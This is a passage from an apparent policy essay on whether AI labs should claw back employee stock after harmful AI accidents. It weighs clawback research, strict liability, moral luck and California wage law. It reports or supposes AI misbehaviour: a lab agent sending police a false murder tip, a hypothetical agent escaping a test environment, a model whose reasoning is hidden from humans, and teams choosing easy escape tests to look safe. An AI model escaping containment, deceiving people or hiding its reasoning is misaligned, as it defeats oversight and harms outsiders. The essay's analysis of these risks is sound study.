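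When one task is easy to measure and another is hard, Holmström recommends paying less for the easy one so that employees are more willing to spend time on the other. He cites BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a warning. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and he thinks this was probably one of the causes.

Employees who hold stock already bear part of the cost of an accident. If the engineer's $2 million of stock loses 30% of its value after an accident, the check saves her $6,000 (1% of $600,000) even without a trigger. A no-fault trigger can then take only the remaining $1.4 million, so it adds $14,000 to her incentive instead of $20,000.

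At a very large company, the damages alone would hardly affect the share price. Damages of $500 million would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its IPO, so an employee with $2 million in shares would lose roughly $670. The price would fall much further only if investors expected the accident to drive away customers, bring stricter regulation or happen again.

### If the company itself is strictly liable

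Whether employees lose stock is a separate question from whether the lab must compensate victims. In October 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing interest in holding AI companies strictly liable. More "rogue AI" incidents had just come to light. In one, an Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The article also warned that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

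US courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Testing a powerful autonomous agent might meet both conditions today, since few companies do it. But a chatbot that millions of people use every day is common, so without a new law its developer might be liable only for negligence.

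A strictly liable company would not have to adopt a no-fault trigger for its staff. According to Shavell's 2005 survey, the two main reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause are that employers often know more about preventing it and that they have more money to pay for it. Employers can respond to this liability by training staff, buying safer equipment or keeping people away from dangerous work. The survey doesn't discuss which pay trigger an employer would choose, but the earlier example suggests an answer.

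A strictly liable lab would have to pay the $500 million, so reducing p from 2% to 1% would be worth $5 million to it. Fifty engineers can achieve this reduction if each does a $15,000 check, for a total of $750,000. A no-fault trigger would not give them enough reason to do the check, because each would save only $400. A fault-based trigger would, if investigators could detect about three-quarters of careless engineers and the lab didn't insist on but-for causation. Even a $10 million investigation would be affordable, because the lab would need one after only 1% of tests, at an average cost of $100,000 per test.

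For engineers, then, the lab would probably choose a fault-based trigger and spend money on logs and audits that make carelessness easier to find. Dismissal already works as a crude fault-based trigger, but a written one would also let the lab take part of an engineer's stock without dismissing them, or recover stock that had vested.

The choice is less clear for D. A vice-president's decision can change p by a whole percentage point, and the lab may not be able to tell how seriously D considered the risks, so a no-fault trigger is more useful here. But a strictly liable lab would not need one to make D limit the number of tests, because it pays for accidents even in careful tests and so already has a reason to run fewer. If the lab were liable only for negligence, a no-fault trigger for executives might be the only financial reason for anyone there to consider the harm from accidents in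 careful tests.

Strict liability would also make it cheaper for a lab to admit that its staff were careless. US employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an internal finding that B was careless could help victims win a lawsuit against the lab. A strictly liable lab would owe compensation whether or not B was careless. It would still have a reason to avoid a finding of serious misconduct, which could lead to punitive damages as well.

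Much of this depends on the lab being able to pay. A start-up worth $50 million could lose no more than that, so reducing p by one percentage point would be worth only $500,000 to it. The engineers' checks would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but they cost $750,000, so the start-up would have no financial reason to encourage them with either trigger. Shavell suggests compulsory liability insurance as one remedy, but it works well only if insurers can observe a company's precautions and charge careless companies more.

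## What studies of clawbacks found about behaviour

Economists have tested clawbacks mostly on executives, and mostly by counting errors in company accounts. They have relied on US companies that adopted clawbacks before the law required it. These companies had their own reasons for adopting them and wrote their own terms, whereas an ideal test would assign different triggers to similar companies at random. The results are therefore better evidence on whether clawbacks change behaviour than on which trigger changes it most.

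### Fewer accounting errors after adoption

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, followed 2,183 US companies outside finance from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 343 adopted a clawback. They later had to correct 11.9% of their annual results from before adoption, but only 1.3% of those from after it.

Clawbacks probably did not cause the whole fall. Adopters were larger than other companies and had more independent boards, and restatements also became rarer at companies without clawbacks. The researchers matched 254 adopters with non-adopters that seemed about as likely to adopt, based on size, profits, past restatements and similar characteristics. They then compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimated chance of a misstatement fell by about six percentage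 points at the non-adopters and by a further six at the adopters, and only the further six are evidence that clawbacks work.

Even six points may overstate the effect, because researchers can match companies only on what they can measure. A board that adopts a clawback may also hire a stricter finance chief at the same time, and no database records strictness. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption* that companies with earlier restatements were more likely to adopt clawbacks. A company that adopts one after an unusually bad year would probably improve anyway.

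Companies that adopted clawbacks had slightly more misstatements from the start than companies that didn't. The gap was about one percentage point after adjusting for other differences, and it could be due to chance. If honest companies were adopting clawbacks to advertise their honesty, adopters should have had fewer misstatements.

Restatements may also become less common after companies adopt clawbacks because fewer errors are found. Auditors charged these companies less and finished sooner after adoption, presumably because they thought the accounts were safer, but auditors who do less work will probably miss more errors. Executives with pay at stake also have a reason to resist a restatement. However, share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits after adoption, as they would if investors trusted the figures more. deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption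 of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, likewise found fewer misstatements and more informative profit figures. But investors might trust a company's figures more just because it has a clawback.

Chan and colleagues reported in 2012 that most voluntary clawbacks of the time required misconduct. They argued that if these clawbacks worked, the stricter Dodd-Frank rule, which doesn't require misconduct, would probably work too. That doesn't follow, because although a no-fault trigger makes pay easier to recover, it also takes pay from careful executives, so they gain less by being careful. But a misconduct requirement is a weak deterrent if boards can rarely prove misconduct. Comparing companies with and without clawbacks can't show which effect is larger.

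### Strong and weak clawbacks

Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, came closer to comparing triggers. They scored 4,464 provisions at 1,534 companies between 2007 and 2013, counting a company once for each year it had a clawback. The score had five equally weighted parts:

- the kinds of pay the company could recover
- the employees it covered
- whether the board had to enforce it
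- how far back it reached
- which events triggered it, and what the company had to prove

The researchers matched 249 companies with strong clawbacks to 249 similar companies with weak ones, and measured how often each group published annual accounts that later needed correcting. A clawback counted as strong if it scored above that year's median.

| Clawback | Before adoption | After adoption | Change in percentage points |
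|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10.68% | 4.50% | −6.18 |
| Weak | 12.24% | 14.47% | +2.23 |

The gap between the two changes is 8.41 percentage points, or about ten after the researchers adjusted for other differences. In a separate comparison, companies with weak clawbacks did no better than companies with none. A lab that announced a vague clawback and left the board free to ignore it might therefore gain nothing.

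Erkens and colleagues checked whether companies with strong clawbacks were just more reluctant to admit errors. Six other measures also improved, including the rate at which outside auditors reported serious weaknesses in financial controls. This is better evidence than the restatement count alone, because executives have less control over what auditors and investors think.

In this study, a fault-based clawback could still count as strong if it covered every employee, reached back five years and required the board to act. About 55% of the provisions required misbehaviour, but this lowered a provision's score by only a quarter of a point on one of the five parts.

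In one check, the researchers gave more weight to fault by scoring the trigger part as zero for any provision that required personal misconduct. This made no-fault clawbacks more likely to count as strong. Strong clawbacks reduced the odds of a misstatement by 69% relative to weak ones in the main analysis, and by 72% in the check. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the other four parts still counted towards the score, so the check provides very little evidence about the effect of dropping the fault requirement.

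It is also unclear how much of the improvement the clawbacks caused. Chief executives' pay fell at companies with strong clawbacks, relative to companies with weak ones. This is surprising because a strong clawback exposes a chief executive to losses from other people's errors, which would be expected to raise the pay they want. Erkens and colleagues concluded that the companies with strong clawbacks had probably also reduced the risk of such errors, for example through closer board oversight, and that the clawback was one part of a wider reform.

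Their result is also fairly sensitive to hidden differences between the companies. An unmeasured quality, such as how seriously a board takes accounting, might affect both misstatements and the choice of a strong clawback. If it made the odds of that choice about 1.6 times as high at one of two apparently identical companies as at the other, the basic misstatement result could become statistically insignificant.

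### A better test of the fault requirement

The stock exchanges' 2023 deadline for adopting no-fault clawbacks allows a cleaner comparison, because listed companies could not choose whether to comply. Among companies that already had clawbacks, only those whose clawbacks required misconduct had to add a no-fault trigger. If restatements then fell further at those companies than at companies whose clawbacks were already no-fault, the new trigger would be a likely cause.

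The new rule also took away most of the board's discretion and stopped companies from reimbursing executives, so researchers would have to compare companies whose old policies were similar in those respects. They would also have to wait for errors to surface. In the 2012 study, misstatements took about fifteen months on average to come to light, so many errors in the 2024 accounts would not have been found until 2026.

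Mandatory clawbacks may also work less well than voluntary ones. *The Costs and Benefits of Clawback Provisions in CEO Compensation* (Chen, Greene and Owers, 2015) models which companies gain from a clawback, and its data support the model's predictions about which companies adopt one. If companies adopt clawbacks where they expect them to work, results from those companies will overstate the benefit to the rest. Erkens and colleagues doubted that a company forced to have a clawback would enforce it as diligently as one that chose it.

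A laboratory experiment avoids selection bias because the researcher can randomly assign participants to different triggers. But participants who stand to lose $20 may not behave like executives who stand to lose $2 million.

### From optimistic accounts to smaller research budgets

An executive can raise this year's profits by making optimistic accounting estimates, such as assuming that nearly every customer will pay, or by cutting spending that would pay off later, such as research or advertising. An auditor can challenge an estimate, and a bad one may lead to a restatement and a clawback. Cutting the research budget may be foolish, but it doesn't make the accounts wrong.

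Chan and colleagues (2015) tested whether clawbacks push executives from the first method to the second. They matched 236 companies that adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that had none, and followed them from 2000 to 2009. They estimated how much each company would normally spend, given its industry and sales, and treated unusually low spending as a sign that executives were trying to raise profits.

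Companies that adopted clawbacks made smaller upward accounting adjustments than the matched companies, by about 2% of assets. Their spending on research, advertising and overheads fell by about 2.4% of assets. When the researchers added up both kinds of manipulation, including sales tactics such as heavy discounts, the total had increased, but only with marginal statistical significance. About 58% of adopters switched from accounting adjustments to spending cuts, compared with 30% of the other companies.

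Among adopters that relied more on cuts to spending such as research, return on assets rose by 1.9 percentage points relative to the comparison companies in the year of adoption, then fell by 2.2 points over the following two years. Their shares also did better at first and worse by the third year. This pattern fits executives raising short-term profit at the expense of later profit better than it fits executives cutting waste.

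The switch happened mainly at fast-growing companies and at companies whose investors traded in and out quickly. Shares in fast-growing companies tend to fall sharply when profits disappoint, so their executives are under more pressure to meet the next target.

The study did not separate fault-based from no-fault clawbacks. But dropping the fault requirement would not have stopped the switch, because a restatement usually triggered both kinds, and cutting the research budget does not cause a restatement. It might even have made the switch more attractive, since an executive could then lose pay over an honest mistake in an estimate.

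A student thesis by Aanen found that after adopting clawbacks, companies published more profit figures that they had defined themselves, outside the official accounting rules, and that the quality of these figures fell. A thesis is weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed study, but the finding fits the same explanation, since an executive who can no longer safely inflate the official figure can draw attention to another one instead.

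### Less risk, and perhaps less effort

Clawbacks also seem to make executives more cautious. Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, found that share prices fluctuated less at companies with clawbacks, partly because these companies invested and financed themselves more conservatively. The result held under three statistical methods. One of them, instrumental variables, relies on differences in clawback adoption that are unrelated to how risky the company already was. If such differences exist, this method addresses the selection problem more directly than matching does.

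Babenko and colleagues also reported in their 2019 working paper that shareholders appeared to benefit from the lower risk. The published abstract describes the effect of having a clawback but does not separate fault-based from no-fault triggers.

In *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior*, Zhang used data on 228 financial firms from 2007 to 2012 and also found that risk fell after firms adopted clawbacks, especially at banks and brokers. But the period includes the 2008 crisis, and many financial firms would have become less volatile afterwards even without a clawback. Separating the two effects would require comparing these firms with similar ones that had no clawback.

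In Chen, Greene and Owers's model, a clawback triggered by restatements reduces misreporting but can also weaken an executive's incentive to work hard. It can make pay a noisier measure of performance, because an executive may do good work and still lose the reward. A no-fault trigger is more prone to this problem than a fault-based one.

### What carries over to AI labs

These studies are more relevant to D, the vice-president who approved the test, than to B, who misconfigured the network block. Chief executives set budgets and can influence accounting decisions, much as D decides which tests go ahead. B made a technical mistake, and studies of company accounts offer little evidence on whether the threat of losing stock makes engineers check their settings.

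Almost a third of the clawback provisions in Erkens and colleagues' sample applied to "employees" in general. When the researchers left employee coverage out of their score for clawback strength, strong clawbacks reduced the odds of a misstatement by about 50% rather than 69%. Broad coverage may have made junior staff more careful, or boards that cover everyone may be stricter in other ways. The researchers could not tell which, because they measured results for whole companies.

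The pay covered by these provisions also differed from AI lab employees' deferred pay. About two-thirds of the provisions covered incentive pay, while only 4% specifically listed stock or options. Almost none had a trigger resembling a no-fault safety trigger. A restatement was a trigger in 81% of the 4,464 provisions, and poor performance in eight. There is therefore little evidence here of how people behave when an accident could make them lose stock that vests with service.

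A lab would also struggle to run a similar study on itself. The researchers had plenty of cases to count because roughly one set of annual accounts in ten contained a misstatement. If a new trigger halved the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% per test, the lab would need about 2,300 tests under each policy, old and new, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Until then, it would have to judge the trigger by measures that change more often, such as evaluation results or the number of reported incidents.

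The switch from accounting adjustments to spending cuts is relevant to such measures, though none of these researchers studied AI labs, so the parallel is an inference. A release team that gets the recoverable $100,000 bonus if its agent fails to escape in 1,000 attempts has good reason not to tamper with the logs, but it can still choose which attempts to run.

If the agent would escape from a demanding set-up once in 500 attempts, the team has a 14% chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without an escape. In an easier set-up, where the agent would escape once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 90%. The team greatly improves its chance of the bonus by choosing the easier set-up, and it doesn't have to falsify anything. The result is accurate, but the lab learns little from it about how the agent would behave under pressure.

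Managers could shift resources in a similar way. If D loses stock whenever an agent escapes from a test environment, D might move staff from research into how customers could misuse the product to containment. Recorded escapes would fall, but the harm might appear only two or three years later, as it did at the companies that cut research, and by then much of D's stock would have vested. A newly listed, fast-growing lab under pressure from short-term investors would resemble the companies where Chan and colleagues found the largest switch.

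A trigger based on serious harm to outsiders is harder for D to avoid than one based on a test score, because picking an easier test won't stop a dangerous agent from doing damage after release. This is an advantage of a no-fault harm trigger for executives, as long as the trigger still applies when the harm appears. A fault-based trigger could also cover the choice of an easy test, but only if the lab had already set a minimum difficulty or could show that a reasonable manager would have chosen a harder test.

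A lab can make the switch harder whichever trigger it chooses. Someone outside the release team could choose the test attempts, and the board could track spending on safety research alongside the number of incidents. Chan and colleagues noticed the problem only because they also looked at research budgets. If they had counted only accounting adjustments, the clawbacks would have looked like a success.

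## Is it fair to lose pay for a harm one did not cause?

If the lab applied the Swiss percentages across the company, C would lose $500,000 after warning that the test environment was not secure. E would lose the same amount without ever having heard of the test. Many people would call that unfair even if it made accidents rarer. Their objection amounts to this argument:

- A penalty is fair only if the person deserves it.
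- People deserve penalties only for things they could control.
- C and E could not control whether the agent escaped.
- It is therefore unfair to take their stock.

The argument assumes that forfeiture is a penalty, and a defender of no-fault triggers can start by denying that.

### Forfeiture as a term of the bargain

A salesperson on commission earns nothing when a customer cancels an order, even if a recession caused the cancellation. The employer promised commission only on completed sales, so nobody has punished her. A lab could likewise promise E stock units on condition that E stays four years and that no agent of the lab does more than $100 million of harm to outsiders. If an agent does, E misses out on the stock because a condition has failed.

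This reply works best for awards that the lab grants after adopting the trigger. E can read the terms, compare them with other offers and ask for more money. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year and E would lose $500,000, the trigger costs E an average of $5,000 a year. The lab can add that to E's salary, with something extra for the risk.

The reply is much weaker if the lab adds the trigger to stock that E already holds. E took the job for stock that depended only on service, and has already done some of that service. The lab can ask E to sign new terms, but if E refuses and has to leave, E loses all $2 million of unvested stock. Almost anyone would accept a small chance of losing $500,000 to avoid that, so E's signature is weak evidence that the terms are fair. The lab would get more meaningful consent if it offered extra stock to employees who accepted the trigger and let the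 others keep their old terms.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), some philosophers of distributive justice similarly think that someone ruined by high-stakes gambling may have a weaker claim to help than someone ruined by an earthquake, because the gambler chose the risk. E is more like the gambler if the trigger was in the contract from the start, and more like the earthquake victim if the lab added it later.

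If every lab offered the same terms, E could not escape them by changing labs. E could still write software for another kind of company, probably for less money, so the terms would hardly be coercive. But E's acceptance would no longer show that E had received anything in return for the risk. Whether the forfeiture term is fair would then depend on what it achieves and how much it takes from E. It achieves very little in E's case, because threatening to take E's stock cannot prevent an accident in another division.

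Employees may freely accept a forfeiture rule and be paid well for doing so, but that doesn't show the rule is fair. Suppose a lab announced that after every serious accident it would pick one employee at random and cancel all of that person's stock. Even if employees knew the rule and received extra pay for the risk, the person picked could still reasonably ask what the rule was for. The lab wouldn't have broken a promise, but it would still need a good reason to make an employee's pay depend on the accident.

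### Luck and control

The second premise of the argument is that people deserve penalties only for what they could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the control principle. The principle explains why we stop blaming a woman for stepping on our toes when we learn that someone pushed her.

Ordinary judgments often conflict with the principle that people should be blamed only for what they can control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in the 1970s as "moral luck". In one example, two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, and one car hits a child who happens to be in the road. Most people blame that driver more, although the only difference between the two is luck.

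B is in much the same position. Suppose an engineer on another team misconfigured an identical block in the same week, but the agent there never tried to escape. Under a fault-based trigger that requires harm, B loses $2 million and the other engineer loses nothing. Zipursky points out in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that tort law works the same way. A negligent driver is liable only if someone is injured, which can be a matter of luck.

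The objection that no-fault triggers make pay depend on luck therefore applies to most fault-based triggers too. A lab could solve this problem by taking the same amount from both careless engineers. For at least some offences, the Model Penal Code, a template for US criminal law, similarly prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime.

Nagel argued that luck also affects the situations people face and the characters they have. E might have made B's mistake if the lab had put E on B's team, and B's carelessness may come partly from upbringing. If people deserve blame only for what was entirely within their control, it is hard to blame anyone, even A, for anything. Nagel did not claim to have a solution.

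These examples weaken the control principle but give little support to a no-fault trigger. B and the driver with bad brakes were both careless, and luck affected how much blame they received. Blaming someone who was not careless at all is a bigger step. If a dog runs in front of a careful driver and dies, we are reluctant to blame that driver more than another careful driver who met no dog. C and E are like the careful driver. Nagel himself wrote that strict liability "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position".

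### Responsibility without blame

Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. D might well feel it after approving a test that caused $500 million in damage, even if the approval was reasonable.

But it doesn't follow that the lab may take D's stock. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that people can be responsible for outcomes without fault, but adds that this kind of responsibility is not necessarily a basis for deserving reward or punishment. Adams is mainly interested in how a person should respond to an outcome they were involved in. A vice-president who gave up a bonus after the accident might be responding well, but that is different from the board taking it.

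*Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (Honoré 1998) gives more support to a no-fault trigger. Honoré argues that to act is to take a chance, because we decide without knowing how things will turn out. A business manager gets credit when the market happens to move in the company's favour, and discredit when it moves the other way. People who claim responsibility for good results must also accept it for bad ones. Honoré calls this "taking the rough with the smooth" and considers it a principle of justice, though philosophers rarely mention it.

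The principle applies only to "those who control a situation from which they may derive either benefit or detriment". D fits this description, because D decided whether the test went ahead and would have shared the credit if it had gone well, but E does not. C worked on the test but, as far as the example shows, had no power to stop it, and C used what influence C had by writing the warning.

Honoré also says that groups such as businesses can be responsible. The lab can therefore owe something for the accident even if no individual was at fault, but he doesn't argue that each member of the group then owes a share.

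His principle also doesn't settle how much D should lose. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger should apologise and help the stranger up, and Honoré accepts that a blameless person may sometimes owe only an apology. He speaks of taking the risk of a "corresponding" detriment. If D stood to gain a $100,000 bonus from a successful test, losing $100,000 after a disaster seems a fair match. A loss of $2 million would need further justification, such as D's large gains from the lab's rising share price.

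### Sharing gains as well as losses

Those gains support a broader argument that could also apply to C and E. Their stock rises when other people do good work. E's 24,100 units would have been worth about $426,000 at Anthropic's valuation at the end of 2025, and they were worth $2 million at the offer price. One employee among thousands can have caused only a tiny part of that rise. If E can keep a gain of nearly $1.6 million that E did not cause, it seems one-sided to object to every loss that E did not cause.

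One answer is that E has a right to the gain without having to deserve it. A lottery winner doesn't deserve the jackpot, but the organisers have to pay it. The argument then depends again on the terms of the award and whether E agreed to them in advance.

A more serious difficulty is that E already shares the losses through the share price, and a trigger also takes part of what is left. Labs usually offer no equivalent gain, such as giving all their staff 25% more stock units when a team completes a test safely. A lab could make the trigger itself symmetrical by paying a bonus for each year without an accident. With a 1% annual chance of losing $500,000, a bonus of about $5,050 would make E's gains and losses equal on average.

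However, the share price may not reflect the whole harm. If the lab doesn't compensate the victims, its shareholders keep the profits from risky testing while outsiders bear the harm. E is one of those shareholders, so it seems fair to ask E to contribute something.

If all shareholders of a company the size of Anthropic bore the $500 million in proportion to their holdings, E's share would be the $670 or so calculated earlier. A $500,000 cut is roughly 750 times as much. At a lab worth $5 billion, E's proportionate share would be $200,000, which is much closer to the cut. Either lab can spread the loss proportionately without a trigger, by compensating the victims and letting the cost reduce the value of everyone's shares.

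The gain-sharing argument is therefore a good reason for a lab to pay victims out of company funds but a weak reason to cancel C's and E's stock, because the value of the cancelled stock goes to other shareholders who profited from the same risks.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

A fault-based trigger avoids these difficulties only if investigators can tell who was at fault. Experiments suggest that people are bad at ignoring luck when they assign blame, even when they want to ignore it.

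Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. Although the students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, they rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, for example when a patient survived a risky operation. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings showed the effect.

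*Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) tested whether people would act on such judgments when money was involved. An agent chose between a safe payment and a lottery for another participant, the principal, who received the proceeds. The principal then divided a separate sum between the agent and a third person. Principals penalised agents for the lottery's outcome, which the agents could not influence. They penalised even agents who had chosen the safe payment, if the lottery would have won.

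It can be reasonable to treat a bad outcome as evidence of carelessness. Friedman suggests in *Moral Luck* that a drunk driver who narrowly missed a child may have been a little less drunk, or a little more careful, than one who hit a child. But this evidence is much weaker in a large team, as the informativeness principle implies. If half of all engineers are careless and one engineer alone controls the risk, an accident raises the chance that this engineer was careless from 50% to 67%. For a member of a large team, the chance rises only to 50.3%.

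Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, ruled out the justification that a bad outcome is evidence of low effort. Principals in their experiment saw exactly how much effort an agent had made, but still judged unlucky agents more harshly than lucky ones who had worked equally hard.

The experiment also tested two possible remedies, and neither worked. Independent third parties were as biased as the principals. Principals who could choose whether to learn about the agent's luck didn't avoid the information. When agents controlled the information, they revealed or withheld it in ways that reduced their punishment.

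None of these participants was a trained investigator with months to study the records, and the sums were small, but the results are worrying for B. An investigator who knows that the agent escaped may see gross carelessness in records that would otherwise have suggested an ordinary lapse. B could then be found negligent and lose $2 million mainly because of bad luck. Under a no-fault trigger, B would still lose the money, but the stated reason would be accurate.

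Hiring an outside investigator will not remove the bias if outsiders share it. Hiding the outcome from the investigator, as suggested earlier for expert witnesses, is more promising, though it may be impossible after a famous accident. The lab should require this, since Brownback and Kuhn's principals did not choose to avoid learning the outcome.

### Fair process

Employees also care about how a company reaches a decision. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied factories whose owner temporarily cut pay after losing contracts. Theft rose at the factories with pay cuts, but it rose less where managers explained the reasons fully and showed regret than where they gave a brief and unsympathetic explanation. Managers used each explanation at only one factory, so other differences between the sites may have contributed. Still, the workers lost pay despite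 having done nothing wrong, so they are a closer parallel to C and E than most executives are.

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed many such studies and found that people generally resent a bad outcome less if they think the procedure was fair. For a no-fault trigger, a fair procedure would include clear notice of the event and the percentage, an explanation when the lab applies it, and a way to challenge the estimate of harm. It could not include a hearing about C's conduct, because that conduct is irrelevant to the trigger, and C would probably find this the most insulting part.

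A fault-based trigger can offer that hearing. It also needs one much more, because the lab is making an accusation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made such an accusation against the three safety researchers it dismissed on 1 October 2026. Press reports don't mention any forfeiture of their deferred pay, but a fault-based trigger would depend on the same kind of internal finding.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the firings. In September the news site The Information described a new technique in OpenAI's model Astra that made more of the model's reasoning invisible to humans. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing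 messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later the company fired all three.

OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies" on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement reproduced by Financial Express, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. The company told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it fired them.

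The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.
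- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons for this, since it generally keeps employment matters private and the evidence presumably includes the secrets it wanted to protect. The researchers may also be leaving out facts that hurt their case.

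The two sides agree on some of what happened, including the contact over Signal and the opened email, but much of the dispute is about whether the rules allowed it. The researchers argued in their letter that OpenAI was writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they had followed the norms of the time. An investigation after an AI accident would often face the same problem, because an unusual accident forces people to improvise.

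A finding of fault may also be a pretext rather than an honest error. Korbak and Balesni had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible, and Korbak believes the company fired him for this, which OpenAI denies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a similar dispute from April 2024, when the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Repeated disputes of this kind don't prove retaliation, because safety researchers who work with outsiders also have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules.

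The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to withdraw from outside oversight. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. The agreements are some evidence against that fear, although thezvi argues that the access falls short of what the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. We can infer little from them about why OpenAI fired these three people.

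A chilling effect can occur regardless of who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. They would presumably be more afraid if such a finding could also cost them $2 million.

### C's position under each trigger

The example has so far assumed that investigators establish the truth, in which case C keeps the stock under every fault-based trigger. If they don't, C may be in more danger of losing it than E. Unlike E, C has given the board a reason to look for a pretext by writing an embarrassing warning. C has also probably handled sensitive documents and argued with managers, so a board that did look would have plenty of material.

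A mechanical no-fault trigger makes it harder to single C out. If every engineer loses 25% when harm exceeds $100 million, a hostile manager cannot raise C's loss to 100%. Managers still have some discretion over the estimate of harm and over who receives new stock afterwards, but less than they would have over a finding of misconduct. In exchange for this protection, C loses 25% like everyone else, which is $500,000.

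Suppose ten careful engineers worked on the test, and investigators make only honest mistakes but wrongly blame 10% of careful people. Under the fault-based trigger, on average one of the ten loses $2 million. Under the no-fault trigger, all ten lose $500,000 each, or $5 million in total. Judged roughly by the total pay careful engineers lose, the fault-based trigger is fairer unless investigators wrongly blame more than a quarter of them. This comparison leaves out the damage to the blamed person's reputation. It also assumes that mistakes are random, but a finding of fault used as a pretext would fall on people like C.

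The lab could exempt anyone who had recorded a warning before the accident. Checking a warning's date requires hardly any judgment, so C would be safe from both the general cut and a hostile investigator. But if a five-minute memo could protect $500,000, engineers would write one before every test, and D would not know which to read. Requiring the warning to identify the weakness that let the agent out would discourage routine memos. It would also let the lab dispute C's exemption, since C had written only that the environment was not secure, without mentioning the network block.

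## Wage law as a limit on no-fault forfeiture

Even if C and E thought a no-fault trigger was fair, California law might stop the lab from using it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, and California wage law generally protects people who work in the state, wherever their employer is incorporated. An employee waiver wouldn't help, because section 219 of the state's Labor Code overrides private agreements that conflict with its rules on paying wages.

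California law gives employers broad freedom to set the conditions for earning a bonus or stock award, but rarely lets them take back pay an employee has already earned. Whether a forfeiture trigger is legal therefore depends largely on when the stock counts as earned.

### The rules on wages and losses

Section 221 of the Labor Code forbids an employer to "collect or receive from an employee any part of wages theretofore paid". The legislature passed it in 1937 to stop kickbacks, in which an employer appeared to pay the full wage and secretly took some of it back. Courts have also applied it to open deductions, and they count bonuses and commissions as wages.

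California also regulates working conditions through wage orders, most of which cover a single industry. The order for shops bars employers from deducting cash shortages, breakages and lost equipment from wages, unless they can show that the employee caused the loss by a dishonest or wilful act or by gross negligence. Under this standard, an employer could not charge B for a loss caused by ordinary carelessness, whereas the FDIC can recover a bank executive's pay for such carelessness.

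It is unclear whether B could rely on this rule. The wage order excludes "exempt" professionals, executives and administrators, and most engineers at a lab are probably exempt. But Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a law firm's guide, notes that later courts have traced the rule to the Labor Code, which has no such exclusion. The firm's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) is more cautious and describes the leading case as "suggesting without deciding" that the Code bars these deductions.

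Section 2802 requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing their jobs. If the victims of the escape sued B, the lab would probably have to cover B's costs. B could argue that the lab defeats the purpose of this section if it pays the victims and then takes B's stock to offset the payment. The argument is weaker for unvested stock, because missing out on an award is not obviously a "loss" under section 2802.

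### Sales staff who paid for other people's returns

The California Court of Appeal's *Hudgins v. Neiman Marcus Group, Inc.* (1995) is the most awkward precedent for a no-fault trigger. Kirby Hudgins sold goods on commission at the Neiman Marcus store in San Francisco. If a customer returned something Hudgins had sold, the store took back the commission, and Hudgins did not object. But the store often couldn't tell who had sold a returned item. The company estimated that these unidentified returns had grown to more than $9 million nationwide in 1985.

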